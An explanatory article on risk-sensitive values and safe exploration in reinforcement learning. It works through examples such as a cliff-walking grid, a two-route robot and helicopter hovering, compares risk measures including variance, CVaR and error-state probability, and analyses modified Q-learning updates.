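# Risk-sensitive values and risk-limited exploration in reinforcement learning: methods, settings and failure modes

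## Why learning by trial and error leads to damaging actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being given the correct answers. It tries an action, receives a score for the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. Researchers have trained programs this way to play backgammon and Go and to fly simulated helicopters. In settings where mistakes have serious consequences, some of the actions the program tries will cause damage. Even a fully trained program may still cause damage occasionally, because the score it maximises is an average. Risk-sensitive methods give lower values to actions that might end badly, while risk-limited exploration restricts what the program may try.

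### States, rewards and values

The agent, or learner, is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position and speed of a helicopter. The learner picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The reward, r, is a single number that the designer defines. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as single flights, trips or games. Each episode ends in a final state, and then the next one starts afresh.

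What the learner tries to maximise is the return, R, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less. The designer sets a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the return becomes

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting gives distant damage less weight. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a loss of 50 that is ten steps away counts as a loss of about 17 now.

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. With accurate action values, acting well is easy: in each state, take the action with the highest Q. This is the greedy choice. Getting accurate values is the hard part. Model-free methods learn them from experience, without estimating how the environment moves from one state to the next. After each step the learner compares its old estimate with a slightly better informed one, made of the reward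 it just received plus the discounted value of what follows. The gap between them is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here s′ is the new state and a′ is an action in that state. The learner then adds ηδ to Q(s, a), which moves its old estimate a fraction η of the way towards the new one. The step size η is one of several hyperparameters, which are numbers that the designer fixes before training starts.

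The two best-known model-free methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ only in their choice of a′, but this choice affects how much damage a learner does. Q-learning uses whichever action currently has the highest value in s′, whether or not the learner takes it. Sarsa, named for the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the action the learner takes next.

### Exploration

A purely greedy learner can settle on a poor choice. If its first try of an action goes badly by chance, its estimate for that action drops, and it may never try the action again. Learners therefore explore by sometimes taking actions that do not look best. Under the ε-greedy rule, the learner has a small probability ε of picking at random from all the actions, and otherwise picks greedily. Under the softmax rule, it picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). A high temperature τ makes the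 choice nearly random, and a low one makes it nearly greedy.

Softmax seldom picks an action with a very low value, but the value becomes low only after the learner has tried the action. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that ε-greedy exploration makes no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. Neither do rules that assume the best about anything untried.

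A standard grid exercise shows how exploration affects Q-learning and Sarsa. A walker has to get from a start to a goal along the edge of a cliff. The walker loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. Exploration is the only source of randomness in this grid, and it causes all the damage. With ε = 0.1, Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, right along the edge, and a random step occasionally takes the walker over. Sarsa's values include the effect of those random steps, so Sarsa settles on a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. If the designer gradually reduces ε to zero, both methods end up on the edge path and the walker no longer falls.

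### Two routes

Now put the chance in the world instead. A robot chooses once per episode between two routes. The short route pays 10 with probability 0.95. With probability 0.05 it ends in damage, which pays −50 and finishes the episode. The long route always pays 6. The mean return of the short route is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 7

A risk-neutral learner maximises the expected return and ignores the spread of returns and the worst outcomes. Here it prefers the short route, which has an expected return of 7, to the long route, which has 6. More training will not change this, because the short route is the correct choice for that objective. Over a hundred trips, the short route earns 700 points and damages the robot five times on average, while the long route earns 600 points and never damages it.

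Increasing the penalty for damage can steer the learner away from the short route, but only under certain conditions. In this example, changing the penalty from −50 to anything beyond −70 pushes the mean of the short route below 6. But the designer can work out that threshold only by knowing the 5% chance of damage, and a learner normally goes into an environment where nobody knows such numbers. A penalty that is large enough can also become too small if the rewards change. With the penalty at −80, the short route is worth 5.5, but if its ordinary reward rose from 10 to 12, it would be worth 7.4 and the learner would go back to it. A larger penalty also has no effect on an action that the learner has yet to try.

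The example also separates two kinds of damage: damage during training, while the learner is still exploring, and damage by the final policy, once exploration is off. Suppose that ε = 0.1 and that a random pick falls on each route half the time. The expected number of damaging trips per thousand is then:

| Route the learner prefers | During training, ε = 0.1 | Final policy, no exploration |
|---|---|---|
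| Short | 47.5 | 50 |
| Long | 2.5 | 0 |

A learner that already prefers the long route still damages the robot on one training trip in 400. That rate may be acceptable in a simulator but not for a single expensive machine. In the row for the short route, exploration prevents a little damage because the random picks sometimes land on the safe route, so turning exploration off is not a general fix.

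The learned values also fluctuate around the expected value of 7. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the estimate for the short route starts at 0. After twenty good trips in a row, the estimate is about 8.8. A damaging trip then produces a temporal-difference error of about −58.8, and one update drops the estimate to 2.9, far below the long route's 6. The learner switches to the long route and takes the short one only on random picks, one trip in twenty. It needs six good trips on the short route before the estimate climbs back above 6, which takes about 120 trips on average if none of the six goes wrong. The policy looks careful during this period, but this is a temporary side effect of the step size. If the step size shrinks suitably over time, the estimate settles at 7 and the preference for the risky route becomes permanent. Sarsa gives no protection here either, because each episode ends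 after one choice, so there is no next action that could make its update differ from Q-learning's.

### Learning about damage by causing it

A model-free learner normally has to experience damage to learn that an action causes it. The learner has only its estimates, and its estimate for an untried action is the initial value the designer chose. A learner with a good model of its environment could predict that an action leads to a crash without trying it.

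This is worse when damage is rare, because a lack of bad experience is then weak evidence of safety. There is a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance that the first twenty trips on the short route all go well, leaving the learner with only 10s to learn from.

The learner is also slow to lower the values of the earlier actions that led to a crash. When a crash ends an episode, a one-step update changes only the value of the last action. The action before it loses value on a later visit, and under Q-learning perhaps not even then, because Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next state. Suppose a craft has tilted past the point of recovery. As long as one command in that state is untried and has a harmless starting value, Q-learning rates both the state and the action that led to it as harmless. With a separate table entry for every state and action, the learner has to crash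 with each command before the value of that earlier action falls. Learners that generalise across similar states, for instance with neural networks, can apply what they learn from a crash to other states sooner, but they can also apply it to states where it does not hold.

Researchers have met this problem most often in helicopter hovering, where the learner has to hold a simulated helicopter as close as possible to a fixed point. *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2014) explains that the thrust of the tail rotor pushes the helicopter sideways, so it cannot stay still even without wind, and that one wrong action can easily lead to a crash. The paper's experiments trained a Sarsa learner with ε-greedy exploration and a competing method on a schedule that nobody could run on a real helicopter. The performance of both levelled off only after around 70,000 episodes, probably because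 exploration had almost stopped by then.

García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of the helicopter task from a 2009 competition. Twelve numbers describe the helicopter's state and four make up each action. An episode lasts 6,000 steps unless the helicopter crashes first. It counts as crashed if it moves faster than 5 metres per second along any axis, drifts more than 20 metres from the target, spins faster than two full turns a second, or tips more than 30 degrees from its target orientation. Conditions like these define the error states, which the designer marks as damage or failure and which usually end the episode.

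One of the tested methods learns to estimate the probability of ending up in an error state, which requires reaching error states repeatedly. On the helicopter task, it took until around episode 3,000 of 5,000 to learn this probability, and crashes became much rarer from then on. In a business simulation where bankruptcy was the error state, the learner never went bankrupt often enough to learn the probability at all. Learning about danger from experience alone is therefore harder when disasters are rare, because the learner has fewer examples to learn from.

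Exploring less can limit how well an agent learns to perform, as García and Fernández found. They started with a controller that hovered safely but badly, and added random noise to its actions to find better ones. With a medium amount of noise, they had no crashes in 5,000 episodes and a total reward of about −180 million. (Rewards in this task are negative because they penalise distance from the target.) Ten times as much noise raised the total to about −76 million but caused some crashes. Another tenfold increase caused more crashes without improving the reward.

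*MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), a simulator for training drones, includes the standard task of hovering, here at a height of one metre. At that height the drone earns a bonus of 0.5 per step, minus small penalties for drift, speed and tilt. The penalty for a crash is 100, which equals the bonus from 200 steps of perfect hovering. As in the two-route example, the penalty for damage is finite, so a risk-neutral learner will accept a risk of crashing if the expected gain in other rewards is larger than the expected penalty.

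### Where a designer can intervene

Engineers often write rules by hand to prevent damaging actions. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter. When it gets too close to the ground, it overrides its learned policy and spins its propellers to gain height. They think this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers can list them all beforehand. A system that runs a power grid can fail in too many ways to list.

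The more general remedies change either the values or the choice of exploratory actions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divides the field in roughly this way. A designer who changes the values makes the learner value the short route below 6, even though its mean return is 7. The greedy choice is then the long route, and the final policy does no damage. But the learner must still gather the experience behind that lower value, and under ε-greedy exploration it will sometimes take the short route.

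A designer who restricts exploration leaves the values of 7 and 6 unchanged and makes the learner less likely to try the short route at random. For instance, Gehring and Precup's *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors* steers the learner towards states where the effects of its actions are easier to predict. This can reduce damage during training. But if the learner still gathers enough experience to estimate the values of both routes correctly, its final policy takes the short one and damages the robot fifty times in a thousand trips. Changing the values and restricting exploration are not entirely separate, since a learner acts greedily most of the time even in training, so any change to the values also changes what it explores.

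A designer can restrict a learner's actions until none of them is dangerous. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), each action selects a flight controller from a finite library, and every controller keeps the craft's tracking error inside a fixed safe region, whatever order the learner tries them in. The learner can therefore explore at random without leaving that region. But building the library requires a mathematical analysis of how the craft moves, and a model-free learner works without that knowledge.

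Without such knowledge, a remedy that adjusts the values must lower the short route's value of 7 by more than 1 point before the robot changes its route. The size of the reduction depends on what the designer counts as risk, which could be the spread of the returns, the size of the worst ones or the chance of damage.

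## Choosing a measure of risk

A measure of risk reduces the range of possible returns to one number, and two reasonable measures can rank the same pair of actions in opposite orders. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe two cases where the average return is a poor guide. One is a policy that will run only a few times, so good and bad luck may not even out. The other is a hazardous task in which the system must never enter certain states.

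### Five measures on the short route

As before, the short route pays 10, or −50 on 5% of trips (mean 7), and the long route pays 6.

Variance is the average squared distance of the return from its mean:

Var(R) = E[(R − E[R])²] = 0.95 × 3² + 0.05 × 57² = 171

The worst outcome is the lowest return that can occur, min R, which is −50.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

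CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_u(R) du

Here q_u(R) is the u-quantile, the return that a fraction u of trips do not exceed. With α = 0.05, the worst fraction contains only damaging trips, so CVaR is −50. With α = 0.1, half of the worst fraction is damaging trips and half is ordinary ones, so CVaR is −20. With α = 0.5, CVaR is 4, and with α = 1 it is the mean return, 7.

The probability of an error state is the chance that an episode starting in state s ever enters one:

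ρ(s) = P(s_t is an error state for some t | s₀ = s)

For the short route this is 0.05.

The fifth measure is the mean absolute temporal-difference error, E|δ|, which some methods use to steer exploration. Once the value of the short route has settled at 7, an ordinary trip gives an error of 3 and a damaging trip an error of −57. The mean absolute error is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 57 = 5.7.

Two more routes, each with a mean return of 7, show the differences. A lucky route returns 4 on most trips and 64 on one trip in twenty. A rare-disaster route returns 7.41 on most trips and −406 on one trip in a thousand.

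| Measure | Short | Lucky | Rare disaster | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Variance | 171 | 171 | 171 | 0 |
| Worst outcome | −50 | 4 | −406 | 6 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | −50 | 4 | −0.9 | 6 |
| Probability of an error state | 0.05 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Mean absolute temporal-difference error | 5.7 | 5.7 | 0.8 | 0 |

The worst outcome does not depend on probability, so it would still be −50 for the short route if damage happened on one trip in a billion. For this reason, García and Fernández call the criterion too restrictive in general. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) remark in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that a self-driving car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. Sometimes, though, caution lowers the average return very little. García and Fernández repeat Heger's example in which one policy averages about 311 but can return as little as 44,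 while another always returns about 310.

CVaR does depend on probability, but the result is sensitive to α. At α = 0.05 the rare-disaster route gets −0.9, far better than the short route's −50, because 49 of every 50 trips in that tail are ordinary. At α = 0.001 the rare-disaster route is worse, at −406 against −50. CVaR also does not measure returns outside the tail, as *An Alternative to Variance* (2023) points out.

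Value at risk is a simpler measure than CVaR, since it is just the quantile q_α. For the short route at α = 0.1 it is 10, the same as if damage never happened. Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example, with one cost that never exceeds 3 and another that reaches ten billion with probability 0.2. At the 0.3 level, value at risk is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so the second is ranked as less risky. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

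The probability of reaching an error state does not reflect how severe the error is, so a scratched casing and a burnt-down warehouse count equally if the designer marks both as errors. By this measure, the rare-disaster route looks fifty times safer than the short route, although its damage is eight times as large.

The mean absolute temporal-difference error has several weaknesses as a measure of risk. Deviations above and below the mean always contribute equally to it, so the lucky route gets the same 5.7 as the short one. In tasks with many steps, it measures how far each step departs from the learner's prediction, but these departures can cancel or build up over an episode. It is also large whenever the estimates are wrong. For example, the first trip on the long route, with a starting estimate of 0, gives an error of 6 even though the route carries no risk.

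### The limits of variance

The usual way to use variance is to maximise E[R] − k Var(R), where the designer chooses the weight k. In the table, this gives the lucky route and the rare-disaster route the same penalty as the short one. Semi-variance, which counts only returns below the mean, fixes the problem for the lucky route, where it is 9, compared with 162 for the short route. It does not fix the problem for the rare-disaster route, where it is still 171.

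A variance penalty can favour an action that is never better than the alternative. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. With a variance weight of 1, the mean plus the variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second. A robot that minimises this sum therefore picks the second, which has a lower variance only because its best outcome is worse.

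Exponential utility is one way to bring the tail back in. The learner maximises

−(1/θ) log E[e^(−θR)]

where a larger θ means more aversion to risk. For small θ this is approximately E[R] − (θ/2) Var(R). Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, argue that mean-variance objectives therefore represent the limit of almost no risk aversion, and that the missing terms matter at moderate levels. The short route bears this out. At θ = 0.1 the approximation gives −1.55, while the exact value is −20.5. But θ is hard to set in practice, according to *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025), and its effect changes with the scale of the rewards.

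Variance is also hard to estimate. Damaging trips make up 5% of trips on the short route but contribute 95% of the variance, so a learner that has seen only twenty good trips would estimate a variance of zero. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine measures of spread in methods that adjust the policy directly. Variance-based measures made the policy updates unstable. The two most consistent alternatives, neither of which squares the deviations, were CVaR deviation (the mean minus the CVaR) and Gini deviation (half the average absolute difference between two independent returns).

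In tasks with several steps, finding the best trade-off between mean and variance can be computationally infeasible, even with a perfect model. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy has a mean return of at least λ and a variance of at most v. A fast method for every such task would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

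The proof turns a known hard puzzle into a control task. The puzzle is to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with the same sum. Half the time, the episode ends at once with a return of 0. Otherwise the agent passes through one state for each number and chooses whether to gain or lose that number. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel exactly. With 3, 5 and 8, the agent can do this by gaining 8 and losing 3 and 5. Finding a zero-variance policy means solving the puzzle, which is hard when the list is long.

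This result is about the hardest cases, so a learner may still reduce variance in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best trade-off. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also gave approximate algorithms that run in manageable time when the rewards are whole numbers of moderate size. Fourteen years later, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still said the problem lacked an efficient approach.

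Minimising variance can also produce strange policies. An agent that has had unexpectedly high rewards early on may seek losses later to bring its total back towards the average. In one of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's tasks, the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, and the agent then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. To get zero variance, it has to choose 0 after a first reward of 1, giving up reward it could have had. It also has to remember its accumulated reward, which an ordinary table of Q(s, a) does not record. Buffet and colleagues note that adding the accumulated reward to the state usually makes step-by-step optimisation possible again for risk-sensitive criteria. The agent then has a larger set of states to learn.

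Under CVaR, the same plan can be unacceptable at the start and acceptable one step later, whatever happens in that step. Suppose that α = 2/3 and that the designer accepts any plan with a CVaR of at least 0. The first step leads with equal probability to state A or state B. The return is then −1 or 3 in A, and −2 or 6 in B, again with equal probability. The CVaR is 0 in both states but −0.375 from the start. Majumdar and Pavone, who give a similar example, recommend applying the risk measure afresh at each step to what follows. This removes the inconsistency, but they concede that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

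### When the return does not show the damage

Variance, the worst outcome and CVaR all depend only on the return, so they can fail when damage barely changes the return. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) illustrates this with a 6 × 6 grid. The eleven cells along the left and bottom edges are error states. One goal is at (2, 2), next to error states on two sides, and the other is at (6, 6), in the opposite corner. The agent chooses one of four directions, but with probability 0.21 it moves in one of the other three instead. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. Entering an error state ends the episode but carries no penalty. The discount factor is 0.9, so an agent that maximises average return is rewarded more for reaching a goal quickly.

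Geibel and Wysotzki set a limit of 0.13 on the probability of ending in an error state. The policy with the highest average return over all starting cells averages 0.46, but it breaks the limit from (5, 2) and (2, 5), both next to an edge. The policy with the lowest risk stays within the limit from all 25 non-error cells. From (3, 3), for example, it leads to the distant goal instead of the near one. Its average return is 0.442, so staying within the limit reduces the average return by at most 4%. Their learning algorithm found a policy between the highest-return and lowest-risk policies that also meets the limit from every non-error cell.

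The worst-case return cannot distinguish these policies, because a run of unlucky moves can carry the agent into an error state under every policy, giving a return of 0. Variance doesn't identify the safer policy either. Geibel and Wysotzki found that heading for the error states as fast as possible does not give a higher variance than heading for the goals as fast as possible. In a simplified case without discounting, a policy that reaches a goal with probability q has a return of 1 or 0 and a variance of q(1 − q). The variance is 0.09 for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time but only 0.0475 for one that crashes 95% of the time, so a variance penalty would penalize the safer policy more.

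CVaR works on the grid, at least from a single starting cell. An episode that ends in an error state has a return of 0, the lowest possible, so the CVaR is above 0 exactly when the probability of an error is below α.

It fails on Geibel and Wysotzki's other task, in which a controller sets the outflow from a tank that feeds a distillation column. The reward at each of 16 steps is minus the squared difference between the outflow and its ideal rate of 0.8. The error states are tank levels outside the range from 0.25 to 0.75. A controller that always chooses 0.8 gets a return of 0, the best possible, in every run. The variance, worst outcome and CVaR of its return are all 0, so it is perfect by all three measures. But it does not adjust the outflow to the tank level. With the inflows used in the experiment, the average level under this policy rises to 0.74, and the level exceeds the upper limit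 in about three runs out of ten.

Geibel and Wysotzki object to accounting for damage by adding a large penalty for error states, because this leaves the actual probability of an error unknown. They also consider a chemical plant where the return is the plant's yield, and think it inappropriate for the same number to include a penalty for an explosion that could kill people. Their measure, the probability of an error, needs no such penalty. It is also easier to learn than variance, because it is the expected sum of a signal that is 1 when an error occurs and 0 otherwise, so temporal-difference methods can estimate it much as they estimate any other return.

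### Risk from chance and risk from ignorance

The calculations so far assume a known 5% chance of damage on the short route, but a learner starts without that figure. Researchers call the risk from this ignorance epistemic and the risk from chance itself aleatory. More experience reduces the epistemic risk but not the aleatory risk, because the chance of damage stays at 5%.

Suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that the short route never causes damage or that it causes damage on 10% of trips. The chance of damage on the next trip is still 5%, so the distribution of that trip's return is the same as before, including its variance and CVaR. But the route's mean return is now either 10 or 4, and the learner could gradually find out which by making more trips.

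Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2020), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two with a utility function U, which for a cautious learner rises less and less steeply as the return grows. Let μ stand for one possible model of the environment. The learner then maximises one of two averages over the models it considers possible:

- for risk from chance, the average of E_μ[U(R)]
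- for risk from ignorance, the average of U(E_μ[R])

The second formula applies U only to the mean return under each model. If the learner knows that the chance of damage is 5%, it compares U(7) with U(6) and takes the short route despite the risk of damage. If it is unsure whether the chance is 0 or 10%, it compares the average of U(10) and U(4) with U(6), and a sufficiently cautious learner takes the long route.

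Eriksson and Dimitrakakis argue that ignorance matters more than randomness in applications such as autonomous driving, where the system is nearly deterministic. They tested caution about each on two small problems, a chain of states and a stopping problem. On a single chain with little randomness, all the methods found the same behaviour. When each episode used a different chain and the learner did not know which, only the method that was cautious about ignorance found a good risk-averse policy. That method needs a set of possible models, which a purely model-free learner does not have.

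A stricter approach is to maximise the mean return under the worst plausible model, which García and Fernández treat as a separate worst-case criterion. In the example, this gives the short route a value of 4, so the long route is better. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) cover such criteria with a general theory that treats the transition probabilities as random, and they work out which measures of the resulting risk still allow step-by-step optimisation.

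Measures of chance are also unreliable when the learner has too little data to estimate them well. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, warn that a CVaR calculated from a single estimated distribution can fail where data are scarcest. After twenty good trips on the short route, for example, the estimated CVaR is 10 at every α. They instead keep every distribution that explains the data nearly as well as the best one, and guard against the worst of them.

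Suppose "nearly as well" means at least a tenth as well. After twenty good trips, any damage probability up to about 11% passes that test, and the lowest plausible CVaR at α = 0.1 is −50. If the next 180 trips also go well, only probabilities up to about 1.1% pass, and the lowest plausible CVaR rises to about 3. The caution decreases with more evidence, as a designer would want from a measure of ignorance.

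### Matching the measure to the damage

Variance suits processes where a deviation in either direction is a fault. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe a machine that must deposit as much material as possible on components while keeping the components alike. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) similarly attributes the continued preference for mean-variance objectives in manufacturing to their single risk parameter, which is tied directly to the engineer's notion of process variability.

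If damage varies in size and the designer can express it in the same units as the reward, as with repair bills, CVaR is a better choice. The designer should set α no higher than a few times the probability of the damage that matters, or ordinary outcomes will dilute the damage's effect on the average.

The probability of entering an error state is the natural measure of risk when damage either happens or does not, as with a collision or a tank level outside its permitted range. Majumdar and Pavone consider limits on such probabilities suitable for yes-or-no events, but not where the size of the loss matters. A designer who faces both minor and catastrophic errors can define separate error states for each kind and limit their probabilities separately.

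The worst outcome is a suitable measure in fewer settings. Majumdar and Pavone find it justifiable for low-level control, such as keeping a vehicle on a planned trajectory. The mean absolute temporal-difference error takes almost no extra computation to track, since the learner already calculates the error δ at every step, but it indicates unpredictability better than it measures harm.

For the robot choosing between two routes, every damaging trip reduces the return by the same 50 points, so CVaR and the probability of damage provide much the same information. The choice between these measures then depends on whether the designer finds it easier to pick α or to set an acceptable number of damaged robots per thousand trips.

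## Changing how action values are updated

A model-free learner revises its action values after every step, and a designer can make it cautious by changing this update. In ordinary Q-learning the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target. Over many updates the good and bad targets average out, which is why the learner ends up risk-neutral. To give bad outcomes more weight, researchers have kept the lowest target instead of the average, lowered the target itself, weighted the errors unequally, and averaged an exponential of the return.

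### Keeping the lowest target

In 1994 Heger proposed minimax Q-learning, which replaces the average with a minimum:

Q(s, a) ← min{Q(s, a), r + γ max Q(s′, a′)}

The update replaces the old value with the new target, with no step size, only if the target is lower, so values never rise. The target still uses the maximum over next actions, so it assumes good choices later and is pessimistic only about chance.

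Suppose the robot in the two-route example starts with a value of 20 for each route and always acts greedily. One good trip on each route lowers the short route's value to 10 and the long route's to 6. The robot then keeps taking the short route until a trip ends in damage, on average the twentieth, which lowers that route's value to −50. From then on it takes the long route, having damaged itself only once. The starting values must be higher than any possible return, because later experience can't raise a value that is too low. For the same reason, one faulty sensor reading can distort a value permanently.

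In Heger's example, which García and Fernández reproduce, minimax Q-learning selects a policy that always returns about 310 over one that averages about 311 but can return as little as 44. Few designers would object to that choice, but the algorithm would make the same one if the riskier policy averaged 3,000, because its update doesn't use the mean return.

Anyone copying the update from a paper should check whether it is written for rewards or costs. *SQT* (2024) writes it for costs, so the outer minimum becomes a maximum and the inner maximum becomes a minimum. The pessimism comes from the outer maximum, although the paper labels the inner minimum as the pessimistic part. The inner minimum selects the best next action, the one with the lowest cost.

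The update also does not depend on how likely each next state is. Suppose gusts of wind can push the walker in the cliff exercise one cell in any direction, whichever way it tries to step. All four moves then have the same possible next cells and the same lowest target, so they end up with equal values. A greedy learner therefore has no basis for preferring moves toward the goal.

Gaskett saw a failure of this kind in 2003, in a cliff grid with random movement and greedy action choice. García and Fernández report that minimax Q-learning was extremely pessimistic there and that the learner never reached the goal. Gaskett concluded that such pessimism can do more harm than good. García and Fernández give no figures, so it is unclear from their account how much randomness causes the failure.

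In 1994, Heger had already suggested a milder criterion that ignores bad returns whose probability is below a chosen α. This is close to value at risk and has the same weakness, since it ignores the damage on the short route once α is above 0.05.

### Mixing in the worst next action

Gaskett's own proposal, β-pessimistic Q-learning, goes back to averaging but lowers the target. It mixes the best and the worst action available in the next state:

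Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η{r + γ[(1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′)] − Q(s, a)}

García and Fernández print this update without the final subtraction of Q(s, a), which must be a mistake. Without the subtraction, the long route's value would rise by 0.6 on every trip at η = 0.1 and never converge. They also note that β = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, which is true only if the update subtracts the old value.

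Suppose the next state offers one action worth 10 and another worth −50. With no reward on the way and no discounting, the step into that state is worth

- 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4 at β = 0.1
- 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50) = −20 at β = 0.5

A greedy learner would take the action worth 10 every time, so the true value of the step is 10. The lower figures underestimate this value because they include the effect of a mistake that the learner would not make.

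The penalty builds up over a long task. For example, a corridor might offer a step forward or a step off the edge in every state. Stepping off gives a reward of −50 and ends the episode, while the last step forward gives 10. At β = 0.1, the forward step is worth 10 in the last state, 4 in the state before it, −1.4 in the one before that and −6.3 one state earlier. A learner three steps from the goal would already prefer to give up if doing so gave a reward of zero. At β = 0.5, the values fall faster, from 10 to −20, −35 and −42.5.

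This fits the other half of Gaskett's experiment. García and Fernández report that at β = 0.5 the learner was as pessimistic as with minimax Q-learning, except that it sometimes reached the goal. This setting weights the best and worst action values equally, but the learner applies that weighting at every step, so the pessimism accumulates.

Gaskett's update has the opposite problem when the danger comes from chance. The robot makes one choice per episode, so there is no next action, and β drops out of the update. The short route keeps its value of 7 at every β, and the robot keeps taking it. García and Fernández describe β = 1 as the minimax algorithm, but here it gives 7 where Heger's update gives −50. The values differ because Heger's update uses the worst chance outcome and the best next action, while Gaskett's averages over chance outcomes and, at β = 1, uses the worst next action.

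Pessimism about the next action makes sense if something other than the learner might choose it. *SQT* describes a malicious adversary who may take control in the next state and try to minimise the return. If the adversary takes over with probability β at each step, the mixed target is the correct expected value. The same is true for a motor controller that sometimes issues the worst possible command. A designer who can estimate how often this happens can set β to that frequency, which for most equipment will be far below 0.1.

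*Balanced Q-learning* (2021) uses the same mix of maximum and minimum but adjusts β during training, mainly to correct an error in the estimates. When action values are noisy, the highest is usually an overestimate, and ordinary Q-learning passes this overestimate back to earlier states. Some earlier corrections went too far and produced underestimates. The method therefore moves between optimism and pessimism during training, partly to speed up learning. Because β is adjusted according to the state of the estimates, it may not match the amount of caution the designer wants.

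### Weighting bad surprises more heavily

Mihatsch and Neuneier's method, from 2002, leaves the target alone and changes how the learner responds to the temporal-difference error δ. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a function u applied to the error:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η u(δ)

u(δ) = (1 − κ)δ if δ > 0, and (1 + κ)δ if δ ≤ 0

The weight κ lies between −1 and 1. A positive κ makes the learner cautious by shrinking its response to good surprises and enlarging its response to bad ones. A negative κ makes it seek risk, and κ = 0 gives the ordinary update.

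The effect on the short route follows from a short calculation. Let q be the value at which the estimate settles. A good trip then gives an error of 10 − q and a damaging trip an error of −50 − q. The estimate stops drifting when the weighted errors cancel on average:

0.95(1 − κ)(10 − q) = 0.05(1 + κ)(50 + q)

Solving for q gives

q = (7 − 12κ)/(1 − 0.9κ)

The value q is 7 at κ = 0, 1.8 at κ = 0.5 and −20 at κ = 0.9. As κ approaches 1, q approaches the worst outcome, −50. The robot switches to the long route once κ exceeds about 0.15.

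These values can also be read as ordinary averages with exaggerated odds of damage. The weighting multiplies those odds by (1 + κ)/(1 − κ), which is 3 at κ = 0.5 and 19 at κ = 0.9. The true odds of damage on the short route are 1 to 19, so at κ = 0.9 they become even, and the value is the average of 10 and −50, which is −20. Shen and colleagues define such a "subjective probability" in general and relate it to how people misjudge probabilities.

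The unequal weights also change how the estimate moves during training. At κ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the effective step size is 0.05 for good surprises and 0.15 for bad ones. Starting from 0, the short route's value rises to 6.4 after twenty good trips, then drops to about −2 after one damaging trip. It then needs 22 good trips to get back above 6, compared with six for the ordinary learner in the same situation. η(1 + κ) should also stay below 1, because above that a single bad surprise pushes the estimate past its target.

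In tasks with many steps, the method penalises the uncertainty of each step separately. If every step on a path gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, without discounting, the method values each step at −κ and n steps at −nκ. At κ = 0.5, a path of 100 steps has a value of −50, which is five standard deviations below the mean, since the total reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The penalties add up even though the positive and negative rewards largely cancel, so the same κ can be mild in a short task and severe in a long one.

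Shen and colleagues generalise the method by allowing any continuous, strictly increasing function u. The value of an uncertain outcome X is then the largest number m for which

E[u(X − m)] ≥ x₀

where x₀ is a chosen acceptance level. With u(x) = x and x₀ = 0, m is the ordinary mean. With Mihatsch and Neuneier's function and x₀ = 0, it is the q calculated above. If u curves downwards, so that losses hurt more than equal gains help, the learner is averse to risk. The value also behaves sensibly in two basic ways. It never falls when every outcome improves, and adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the value. The first of these properties rules out the choice in Majumdar and Pavone's example, where a variance penalty favours a controller whose only distinction is a worse best outcome.

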